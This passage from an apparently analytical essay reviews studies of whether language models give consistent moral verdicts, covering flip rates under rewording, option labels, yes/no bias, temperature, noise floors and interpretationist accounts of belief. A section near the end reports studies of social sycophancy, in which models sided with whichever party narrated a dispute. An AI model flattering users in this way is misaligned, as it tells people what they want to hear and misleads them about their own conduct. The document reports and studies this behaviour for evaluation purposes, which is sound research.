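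In the clear scenarios, most models usually chose the action that human annotators preferred. In the ambiguous ones, most were uncertain. A few, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, still clearly favored one action, with an average entropy of about 0.7, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20. For example, one scenario asked whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 each, at least 75 percent of the time, chose not to help.

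Some small OpenAI models were fairly certain of their answer to each form of a question but chose differently when the form changed, even in the clear scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues found these models hard to interpret because they appear to hold definite beliefs that depend on how the question is asked. Models were less certain in ambiguous scenarios but about as consistent across question forms.

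The researchers used a score of 0.6 as the cutoff between consistent and inconsistent models, which is lenient. With two forms of a question, a model that answered "wrong" 85 percent of the time under one and 15 percent under the other would score 0.61 and so count as consistent.

### Comparing the principles behind answers

A verdict is only a small part of most replies. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether a model follows the same principle when a question is reworded. They took 10,000 moral questions, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and collected answers from 11 models. For every answer, they generated a "rule of thumb" that it seemed to follow, such as "you should not lie to a dying person". They then used software to convert each rule into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the rules were.

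Their measure, semantic graph entropy, treats the rules as points in a network and the similarities $s_{ij}$ as the links between them. Each rule gets a weight equal to its share of the total similarity. Leaving out each rule's similarity to itself, this is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}}$$

Suppose three wordings of the nurse question produce the rules "never deceive patients", "do not lie to the dying" and "a kind lie to the dying is fine". The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the third. Each rule's similarities to the other two add up to 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6, and dividing these by their sum gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The entropy of the weights is 1.52 bits, which is 96 percent of the maximum for three rules.

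The next step is to turn this into a score on which higher means more consistent. As printed, the remaining formulas give scores above 1, and restoring a missing minus sign would give identical rules the lowest score. The stated purpose makes sense if the entropy is multiplied by the average distance between rules, meaning 1 minus the average similarity. That distance is 0.5 here, so the score is

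$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.96 = 0.52$$

Three identical rules would score 1. In this example the entropy makes little difference, and the score is close to the plain average similarity of 0.5.

The highest score was 0.681, which GPT-3.5 Turbo reached when Bonagiri and colleagues compared the answers themselves instead of the rules. GPT-4 scored 0.641 and the smallest model 0.243. The researchers concluded that even the leading models of the time were morally inconsistent. But a model can lose points for changing its reasons as well as its verdict, so the score doesn't show how often the verdict stayed the same. A model that condemned the nurse in every reply could lose points for citing honesty in one and respect for the son in another.

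A further experiment separated resampling from rewording. The researchers asked 500 questions five times each, either in identical words or in five paraphrases, at several temperatures. Raising the temperature made answers to identical words less consistent but barely changed consistency across paraphrases, which was already low. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a model's answers to the same wording more consistent without making the model insensitive to rewording.

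### Controversial topics and a human comparison

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their roughly 8,000 questions covered more than 300 topics and included "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and two of the researchers checked the English ones. In 657 cases on controversial topics, they found only three that changed the meaning.

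Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as human participants, or more so, across paraphrases and related questions. However, the measure favours the models. Like the measure from 2023, it depends on how far probabilities move, and for questions with two answers it runs from 0 to about 0.46, a complete reversal. The researchers read the models' probabilities directly, but people gave only one answer to each wording, so each of their probabilities was 0 or 1. A nearly undecided person who switched from "wrong" to "not wrong" would score 0.46. The model in the nurse case, which moved from 0.70 to 0.45, would score only about 0.09 (taking the square root of the divergence, which gives the maximum of 0.46).

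The differences between topics are more informative because they come from the same model and measure. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. It scored close to 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. For GPT-4o, the gap between the two groups was only about 17 percent. Related questions can also deserve different answers, since someone may think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it.

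Llama 3's base version, which had no chat training, was more consistent overall and varied less from topic to topic. A model can be consistent in this sense without having a firm opinion, since one that gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every question would get a perfect score.

### When the label decides

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found much larger effects from morally irrelevant changes to the prompt. In their dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The original prompt called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". Other versions called them "(A)" and "(B)", swapped their order, changed the punctuation or slightly altered the instructions, making 16 prompts in all. They ran 50,000 dilemmas at a temperature of 0.6 and also tested clear cases, in which one outcome killed people and the other spared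 them.

| Model | Answers changed by the new labels | Dilemmas answered the same way under all 16 prompts | Clear cases answered correctly under all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 0.01% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 1.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 12.6% | 64.5% |

With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always chose "(B)" when it gave a valid answer, regardless of which group "(B)" would kill. Those answers hardly seem to reflect a moral belief of any kind. The largest model was much more consistent, but its answers still changed in about a fifth of the dilemmas.

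Oh and Demberg don't report how often answers change when the same prompt is rerun, and at a temperature of 0.6 some would have changed without any new labels. Their smallest edits provide a rough substitute for that rate. Separating the parts of the prompt with a pair of vertical bars changed 10.9 percent of the largest model's answers, including changes due to random variation. The new labels changed nearly twice as many, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

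Requiring the same answer under all 16 prompts is a strict test, because one changed answer fails it. If the edits had changed answers independently of one another, at the rates the researchers measured, only about 2 percent of the largest model's answers would have stayed the same under every edit. The actual figure was 12.6 percent, so the model must have been much more consistent on some dilemmas than on others.

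Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models understood the task but could not reason reliably about conflicting values. Their results on clear cases support the claim that the models understood the task. The claim about their reasoning is less certain, because a model that weighed the values competently and found them nearly balanced would also be easily swayed either way.

### Ten pairs of paraphrases

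Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found little sensitivity to rewording in five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Madur tested each model with its reasoning switched on and off, except Gemini, which could not switch its reasoning off completely and used the lowest setting instead. The 100 scenarios included 10 that appeared in two wordings. Each model gave the same verdict to both wordings in 9 or 10 of the 10 pairs, in both modes. Madur rejected the hypothesis that rewording would produce a meaningful number of reversals.

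Ten pairs are too few to support that. A model whose verdicts differ between wordings in 20 percent of all such pairs would still give matching verdicts on at least 9 out of 10 about 38 percent of the time. Even 10 matches out of 10 are compatible with a true flip rate as high as 31 percent. Madur acknowledges that the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. To measure a flip rate of 5 percent to within 2 percentage points, a researcher would need about 450 pairs.

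Across five models and two modes, the verdicts agreed in 94 of 100 comparisons. These comparisons all used the same 10 pairs, so they are better evidence about those pairs than about how the models would handle others.

The study also gives some idea of how much verdicts vary under resampling. Madur asked for each verdict three times, and the answers differed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Three of the models ran at a temperature of zero, which should have removed most of this variation. Three repeats also miss much of the variation, for the same reason that unsteady models can pass the MASK benchmark's check.

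Switching reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek and 9 percent for Qwen. The models more often changed the ethical theory they named as the basis for their verdict, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios. The comparison between models is uneven because Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens and Qwen averaged 2,639.

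### Larger tests from 2026

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, with 1.35 million trials across ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at a temperature of 1. Huang asked the models about the same act in opposite ways, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

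The analysis separates a model's view of the act from its attraction to a particular answer. Let $p_+$ be the probability that it endorses the act when endorsing means saying "yes", and $p_-$ the probability that it does so when endorsing means saying "no". Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the model's stance, from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), and $b$ is its bias towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve of what the nurse did?" 20 percent of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose it?" 60 percent of the time. Its stance is −0.2, slightly against her, and its bias is −0.4. A researcher who asked only the first question would think it firmly condemned her, and one who asked only the second would think it leaned towards excusing her.

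The largest bias Huang found was −0.91, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off. On average, that model answered "no" to nearly everything. By also varying which answer came first, Huang attributed −0.70 of the bias to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position.

Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias on the yes-or-no questions. But when neutral labels such as "A" and "B" replaced "yes" and "no", it tended strongly (+0.42) to affirm whatever the question proposed, approving when asked about approval and opposing when asked about opposition. Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at its highest reasoning setting but larger with reasoning off.

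The models were more consistent when Huang asked them to rate each course of action on a numerical scale. Across 24 equivalent versions of the rating question, a model's stance typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to +1. Much of the inconsistency in the yes-or-no answers therefore came from the answer format. The main results cover only 18 dilemmas, and Huang points out that more trials make the figures for those dilemmas more precise but don't show how models would respond to others.

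Researchers can reduce some of this instability by training a model or just by adding examples to its prompt. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the order of the options in the ambiguous scenarios from the 2023 survey, which flipped 14.3 percent of their original model's verdicts. Training the model on moral arguments lowered this to 6.6 percent. Putting four chosen examples in the original model's prompt instead lowered it to 2.1 percent, and arbitrary examples lowered it to 4.3 percent. Training had almost no effect on a different kind of inconsistency, siding with whoever tells the story, which went from 45.3 percent to 44.0 percent.

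### Why the results seem to conflict

Differences in what each study changed explain much of the disagreement. Madur reworded the scenarios but kept the answer format, while Oh and Demberg mostly changed the format, as did Huang. A model can be fairly robust to rewording and still tend to choose whichever option is labeled "(B)". This fits the finding from the Reddit disputes that protocol affected verdicts more than anything else.

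A model that gives the same verdict each time a prompt is repeated may still change it when the prompt is rearranged. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is not a moral task. On one set of comparisons, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, matched its own majority verdict in 99.5 percent of repeated runs but reversed 18.9 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Claude Opus 4.6 matched its majority verdict in 97.9 percent of repeated runs and reversed only 3.8 percent after the swap. A researcher who only repeated the prompt would have wrongly ranked Qwen as the more consistent model.

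Consistency also depends on the choice of cases. Llama 3.1 70B was far more consistent on clear cases than on dilemmas, chat models were less consistent on controversial topics, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found reversals concentrated in ambiguous disputes. A test made up mostly of easy cases will therefore make any model look consistent. In Madur's study, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios with reasoning off. Several scenarios were famous, such as the trolley problem, and their standard answers were probably in the models' training data.

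Stronger models are usually more consistent, but not always. Llama 3.1 70B was much less sensitive to labels than the smaller models, but GPT-4 was less consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo as measured by semantic graph entropy, and some of the newest models Huang tested had large biases. Doing well on factual questions doesn't guarantee consistency either, since Matta and colleagues found that rewording factual questions also shifted models' confidence.

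Temperature also affects the results, as in the nurse case. So does the number of samples, since a few may not show which verdict the model favours. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimated that, on 29 non-moral judging tasks, a majority vote needed an average of 11 repeats to have a 95 percent chance of matching the verdict from 50 repeats. Most of the moral studies drew fewer than 11 samples per prompt.

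Finally, a model's answers to individual cases may change even when its average stays the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a dog in a raincoat or an unframed watercolour left out in the rain. It found no reliable change in how often four models put subjects like the dog first. That is good evidence that rewording did not push the models in one direction. But if 30 answers had switched from the dog to the painting and 30 others from the painting to the dog, the average would have stayed the same despite 60 reversals. Someone who wants to know what a model believes about the nurse therefore needs its answers about her, not an average over hundreds of other cases.

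## When a new wording asks a new moral question

A reversal counts against a belief only if both answers were to the same question. If the paraphrase had been "Did the nurse do wrong in telling him this, as she had told several patients before him?" and the model had condemned her more often, its answers would not be inconsistent, because the paraphrase added a fact about her. An extra comma adds no information. Most of the rewordings that researchers use fall somewhere between these two cases, and a flip rate doesn't show how much a rewording changed the question.

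### What makes two wordings equivalent

Two prompts ask the same moral question if they convey the same facts and ask the same thing about them, though neither condition is easy to check.

No story states every fact that matters, so readers infer the rest from how it is told. If a narrator adds "I feel terrible about this", the events are the same, but we learn that she takes the harm seriously. If an outsider tells the story instead, we have less reason to suspect that facts that would embarrass her are missing.

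A new wording can also change the moral question. A driver who dents a parked car in a moment of inattention is at fault, but few people would call him an asshole, the word the Reddit forum uses. A detail can matter to one question and not to another. The nurse's remorse is good evidence of what sort of person she is and how harshly to blame her, but it can hardly change whether the lie was wrong when she told it.

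If the model has a credence, Bayes' rule gives the effect that a piece of evidence $e$ should have on it:

$$\frac{c(\text{wrong} \mid e)}{c(\text{not wrong} \mid e)} = \frac{c(\text{wrong})}{c(\text{not wrong})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{wrong})}{P(e \mid \text{not wrong})}$$

The last fraction compares how likely we would be to come across $e$ if the nurse did wrong and if she did not. When it equals 1, $e$ is no evidence and the credence should not change. For the credence to move from 0.70 to 0.45, the fraction would have to be about 0.35. We would then have to be nearly three times as likely to come across the paraphrase if the nurse did nothing wrong as if she did, which is hard to believe of "did the nurse do something wrong". An added sentence about what the dying man had asked for could easily be evidence that strong.

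### Small edits and the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's work on Reddit disputes is the fullest attempt to change the wording while keeping the moral conflict fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each of 2,939 disputes, and four other models judged them, producing 129,156 judgments. The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information.

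Three of the 11 versions had surface edits, such as a change in the weather. Six added or replaced a sentence meant to sway the judge, and two changed the point of view. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the most common verdict across three runs of the original.

| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Surface edits | Persuasive sentence | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
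| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits did little more than resampling does, since 7.5 percent lies within the noise floor of 4 to 13 percent. But the first column measures something different from the others. It counts a dispute if any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip requires one particular new answer to differ from the usual one. Suppose a model gives one verdict with probability $p$ and another with probability $q = 1 - p$. Then

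$$P(\text{three runs disagree}) = 3pq, \qquad P(\text{a fourth differs from the majority}) = pq(1 + 4pq)$$

The second figure is between one third and two thirds of the first, so a fair noise floor for the flip rates averages about 3 to 6 percent. Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own, most clearly in GPT-4.1.

Some of that effect may have been justified. One "surface" edit deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a dispute about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts.

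Flips between identical runs are the simplest to interpret, because the question cannot have changed. If the two verdicts are incompatible, at least one is false, which fits the unsafe-belief view that the model could easily have given a false verdict. A steady credence near one half would also produce such flips. They support the no-belief view in only a minority of disputes, since three runs agreed more than 90 percent of the time. But three matching answers are weak evidence of steadiness, as with the MASK benchmark.

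### Undecided and settled disputes

To measure how undecided each model was, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used normalised entropy. This is the entropy $H$ that Scherrer and colleagues used, divided by the most it could be with $K$ possible verdicts:

$$NE = \frac{H}{\log K}$$

Here $K$ is 5. If 12 of 15 samples clear everyone and 3 blame the narrator, $H$ is 0.50 using natural logarithms. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.61, gives 0.31. The nurse's 70 to 30 split scored 0.881 with two possible verdicts but would score 0.38 with five, so scores from studies with different numbers of verdicts are not comparable. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043. DeepSeek averaged 0.157, roughly the score for a dispute where 14 of 15 samples agree.

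The paper's abstract reports that self-disagreement predicts flips with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71. The lower range given earlier, 0.23 to 0.49, comes from a stricter analysis that compares each altered version with the first run and calculates entropy from the other 14 runs. It is the safer estimate because no run is used to measure both flips and self-disagreement.

Even this correlation is partly arithmetic, since a model whose verdicts are split will often give a different one whether or not the text changes. At a normalised entropy of 0.4, the fitted curves predict flips 35 to 55 percent of the time. A 10-to-5 split in verdicts has about that entropy, and two samples from it would disagree 44 percent of the time with no edit. In these disputes, rewording seems to have changed the verdict little more often than resampling alone would.

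At an entropy of 0.05, resampling alone would change about 3 percent of verdicts, but the curves predict 15 to 25 percent. The curves are rough, since they put even these settled disputes above the overall flip rate of 12.4 percent, but half the predicted rate would still be well above 3 percent. Wording therefore had its clearest effect where the model's verdicts had seemed settled, and a steady credence near one half cannot explain those flips.

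### What a temperature of 0.4 hides

The models ran at a temperature of 0.4, which makes answers less varied than at the temperature of 1 that Keeling and Street recommend. Because the main prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, the earlier arithmetic for one-token verdicts approximates the effect of the lower temperature. For the nurse, the effect would be as follows.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.4 |
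|---|---|---|
| "Wrong", first wording | 70% | 89% |
| "Wrong", paraphrase | 45% | 38% |
| Two answers to the first wording disagree | 42% | 19% |
| Answers to the two wordings disagree | 52% | 60% |

At the lower temperature, the noise floor falls by more than half and the effect of rewording looks larger, even though the model computes the same logits. The noise floor of 4 to 13 percent therefore applies to these models at only one temperature. At a temperature of 1, the noise floor would probably be higher and the difference between resampling and rewording smaller.

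### What a change of narrator adds

Changing the point of view flipped about a quarter of verdicts, far more than resampling could explain. In 37.9 percent of the disputes, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat the narrator's perspective as a clue to the social situation.

The narrator's voice may account for only a small part of this. One of the two versions kept the first person and only removed the references to Reddit, so that "AITA for…" (short for "am I the asshole") became "Am I at fault for…". This flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts. The other version retold the story in the third person, about "the main person", and flipped 27.3 percent. Most of the effect appeared without a change of voice, so something else the two versions shared must have caused much of it.

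The answers may have changed because the new wording asks a different question. The labels changed along with the story, from "You're the Asshole" and the forum's other verdicts to labels such as "at fault". A model that thinks a narrator was slightly at fault but not an asshole should give different answers. Another possible explanation is that a model that has read many Reddit threads predicts how that community would vote, and stops doing so once the references to it are gone.

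The rewording may also have changed the disputes slightly. Two reviewers checked 100 altered texts and agreed that all kept the core conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even their most faithful rewrites can alter how deliberate an act seems or how close the people are to each other.

Many flips also did not reverse the verdict on the narrator. Across all the altered versions, 58 percent of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The rest were changes such as from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault", which a judge could make while still believing that the narrator did wrong.

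If a change of narrator is evidence, the flips it causes don't suggest that the model lacks a belief. The two verdicts concern slightly different cases, so both may be true and neither needs to be unsafe. A credence should change with new evidence, and Schwitzgebel's conditions explicitly allow a believer to change her answer in response to it. If the change of narrator is not evidence, the same flips are evidence against a steady credence, and the model lacks the full pattern of a belief. The 24.3 percent includes both kinds of flip, in unknown proportions.

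### A sentence of remorse or self-defence

The persuasive sentences are easier to interpret because most of them add information. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" describes the narrator's past conduct, and "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" reports other people's opinions. Among the sentences meant to increase the narrator's blame, those reporting other people's opinions had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. They might reasonably sway a human judge too.

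Adding a self-defence made the models more likely to blame the narrator, the opposite of the intended effect. In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. The original ended with him asking whether he was the asshole, and three of the four models blamed no one. When that question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

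His actions toward his girlfriend hadn't changed, but his certainty is some evidence about how he behaved, because a man who wonders whether he overstepped is more likely to have been gentle than one who is sure he didn't. The edits could also remove remorse. Gemini had instructions to delete anything that contradicted the new sentence, and in another dispute it cut "I felt bad for blowing up". Across all disputes, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 points. That small shift is about what we would expect from a judge who gives weak evidence a little weight, but changing three of four models' verdicts with one sentence looks excessive unless those models were nearly undecided to begin with.

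### The same dispute in another answer format

When the story stays the same and only the instructions change, a different verdict can't be defended as the answer to a new moral question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested such changes on 1,200 texts, 100 of which were unaltered disputes. On the unaltered disputes, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the instructions to a separate message changed 22.5 percent. Moving the instructions changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude's, although GPT-4.1 had been more consistent than Claude when the prompt stayed the same.

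Over the whole sample, any two of these structured protocols agreed 67.6 percent of the time. All three matched in 59 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the model. The abstract's lower figure for three-way agreement, 35.7 percent, seems to include a free-form protocol with no instructions.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 24.3 percent for point of view, because the sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1. Half of the sample was therefore disputes in which everyone or no one was at fault, and those verdicts flip most. In the full collection, 55.6 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict. An ordinary set of disputes would probably show fewer flips from format, and the noise floor is probably higher in the balanced sample too.

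Verdicts from the free-form protocol differed from those of the structured ones more than half the time. Verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, and 21 percent of the replies gave no verdict. Some of this difference comes from how another model sorted the replies into the five categories. On 59 replies that two people also classified, the model matched one of them 47.5 percent of the time and the other 55.9 percent. It did much better at telling whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

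Sending a story without a question also invites a different kind of answer. A friend can comfort someone who describes a quarrel without saying they were in the right. Similarly, a model could believe the narrator did wrong and not say so.

Moving the instructions is the more damaging test of whether the model holds moral beliefs. The position of the instructions is not evidence about the dispute, so it should not affect the model's credence. On the dispositional account, a tendency to condemn that depends on this position is a poor fit for a belief, and so are the verdicts in Oh and Demberg's experiment that changed with the option labels. Someone who argues that the model has unsafe beliefs can still say that it believes each verdict as it gives it, but then a change of layout could be enough to make it believe a false one.

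Extended reasoning made the models' verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave matching verdicts under all three structured protocols 67.8 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2 percent with it. DeepSeek did so 58.6 percent of the time without reasoning, and its reasoning version, R1, did so 61.3 percent of the time.

### A contradiction rate of 78 percent

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report a much higher figure in *Incoherent by Design?*, with contradiction rates of up to 78 percent. They gave three small open models four scenarios, one of which closely resembles the nurse case. In that scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia asks for her husband every morning when she wakes. He died five years ago, but her child tells her that he is at the grocery store.

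For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts in the style of each of three ethical traditions: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by results; and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. Software agents built on Gemini and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. They then checked each pair of answers from the same model, scenario and tradition for contradictions.

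The 78 percent figure comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs were contradictory. Across the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs were contradictory, or about 18 percent.

The three deontological prompts about the mother do not all pose the same moral question. The first describes lying to her as a violation of a universal duty, followed by "Is this morally correct?" The second describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her, followed by the same words. A person who firmly approves of the lie should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Each prompt also contains an argument for a conclusion, so the model may be responding to that argument.

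The method does more than count "yes" and "no", so it does not classify that pattern as a contradiction. But it can classify answers as contradictory even when they reach the same verdict. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured the lie in all three of its answers, yet two of the three pairs counted as contradictory. This was because one answer said a strict Kantian ethic forbids every lie and another said a strict rule always requires the truth, while the third said Kantian ethics can make an exception for someone with diminished capacity. The inconsistency was about Kant, or perhaps about how strict a Kantian to consider.

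Llama 3.1 8B scored worst, with all three pairs of its answers marked contradictory. Each answer ended with a list of what the morality of the choice depends on: motives and consequences in the first, the balance of honesty against harm in the second, and motives and the mother's needs in the third. The translation turned "depends on" into "if and only if", which made the three lists conflicting definitions of moral correctness. In ordinary English the lists are compatible, just as someone's arrival time can depend on both the traffic and when she leaves.

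The method also missed a real reversal. In a scenario about library funding, Llama first preferred expanding the busy branches, then spreading the money evenly, then expanding the busy branches again. Nokhiz and colleagues recorded no contradictions. Their figures are therefore unreliable as a measure of how often these models reverse a moral verdict, and could be too high or too low. They conclude that a model needs coherent principles before anyone can align it with human values. That may be right, but the 78 percent figure doesn't adequately support it.

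### Siding with both parties

Another way to test for a stable view is to let each party to a conflict tell the story. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies models' tendency to protect a user's self-image too much. In one test, eight models cleared the writer, on average, in 42 percent of Reddit posts where the top-voted comment had blamed the writer. Those models might just have been lenient. In a later version of the work, Cheng and colleagues also presented conflicts from the opposite side, and in nearly half of them models supported whichever party was speaking.

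Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated this test on newer models with 1,000 pairs of stories. In one pair, a 15-year-old asks about "getting mad at my mom" for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about going out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". Answering "not the asshole" to both stories counts as moral sycophancy.

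Those two answers are compatible because the questions are about different acts. A mother may be entitled to an evening out even if her hungry child is entitled to be annoyed. In her version, the mother also says that she needed the break. The models could answer only "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole", so a model that thought nobody had behaved badly had to answer "not the asshole" both times. A high score is better evidence of bias towards the speaker than of contradictory beliefs, but a model that firmly believed most family quarrels are nobody's fault would also score high.

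Comparing two ways of using the same model avoids this problem. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3 percent of pairs through the developer interface and in 43.0 percent through its public chat product. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat product. The stories were identical in both settings, so differences between the parties' accounts cannot explain these gaps. Random sampling cannot explain much of them either. When Klem and Peters repeated each prompt three times in the chat products, 91.4 percent of the classifications were unanimous, and their conclusions did not change when they set the developer interface's temperature to zero.

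Chat products often add hidden instructions, safety filters and memory, but Klem and Peters could not determine which of these was responsible. Whatever the cause, it acted like a change of protocol. Reasoning may reduce the tendency to side with the speaker. Wang (2026) audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found less of this tendency in DeepSeek R1.

### Telling competence from imitation

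If some changes should move a verdict and others should not, a low flip rate is not enough, since a model that condemns every lie would have one too. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, ask what would show that a model reaches good verdicts for good reasons. They name three obstacles:

- **The facsimile problem:** a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.
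- **Moral multidimensionality:** moral decisions depend on many considerations, moral and non-moral, whose relevance varies with the context.
- **Moral pluralism:** people around the world hold different moral views, and the same model serves all of them.

Their remedy is to combine adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of competence. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they think proof of competence would be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also doubt that existing evaluations adequately measure moral reasoning.

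In the nurse's case, a confirmatory test might add that the dying man had once begged the staff never to lie to him, which should make a competent judge readier to condemn her. An adversarial test might keep the familiar outline of a kind lie at a deathbed but make the man unconscious, so that nobody is deceived. A model that had only learned what people write about deathbed lies might judge her exactly as before. Other versions could change the hospital's name or the position of the instructions, which should not change the verdict. The difference between how a model responds to morally relevant changes and how it responds to irrelevant ones is more informative than either response alone.

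Moral pluralism limits how far anyone can automate this, because deciding which details matter is often a moral judgment. A strict Kantian may think the nurse's kindness has no bearing on whether she did wrong, while a virtue ethicist may think it is central, so they can disagree about whether two versions of her story raise the same moral question. A researcher who wants to stay neutral can ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether a detail should make a difference. If it answers that the nurse's tears are irrelevant but changes its verdict when she cries, its answers are inconsistent by its own standard.

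## Whether one underlying state explains the varied answers

A model whose verdict changes with an irrelevant detail may still have a stable opinion that its verdicts reflect inaccurately. A cheap bathroom scale gives a slightly different reading each time, and may read low every time if it stands on a carpet, even though the person's weight hasn't changed. If a model's answers about the nurse are like these readings, a researcher should be able to infer the underlying state from some of them and use it to predict the others.

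### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, makes this kind of prediction the test of belief. Smolin and Wilder take their definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The dispositional account also relies on behaviour, but it compares a system's tendencies with the pattern for one particular belief. An interpretationist assigns beliefs and desires together, and can treat a verdict that doesn't fit them as an error as long as they predict most of what the system does.

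According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), supposing that something has beliefs and desires explains its behavior well enough only if the supposition gives a simpler explanation than we would otherwise have and predicts accurately in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that have not come up. The supposition meets this standard for people but not for apples, since supposing that an apple wants to reach the ground adds nothing to the physics of its fall.

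Thermometers are a harder case, because we could predict a thermometer's readings by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to tell us. On pure interpretationism, that predictive success is enough for the thermometer to have the belief and the desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention this as a possible reason to prefer what the philosopher William Child calls supplemented interpretationism, which adds a further condition.

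### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder turned the idea into an experiment. Each of their cases contains an unknown fact: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game is a werewolf, or whether one group in a social science experiment scored higher on average than another. They collected 500 cases of each kind and asked each model the same 16 questions about every case, at a temperature of 1. For a patient, the questions were as follows.

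- Three asked how likely the disease was. The model gave a number between 0 and 1, picked a point on a five-point scale, or picked one of five ranges.
- One asked for a plain decision about whether to screen the patient.
- Twelve asked for a decision on stated terms. Four set a threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20 percent". Four gave the relative costs of the two possible mistakes, and four offered a bet.

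The last twelve questions form matching sets. Suppose a bet wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if not. For someone whose degree of belief that the patient is ill is $z$, the expected gain is $4z - (1 - z)$, which is positive when $z$ is above 0.20. Someone who thinks that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one should also screen when $z$ is above 0.20. A coherent agent who doesn't mind risk would therefore answer all three versions the same way.

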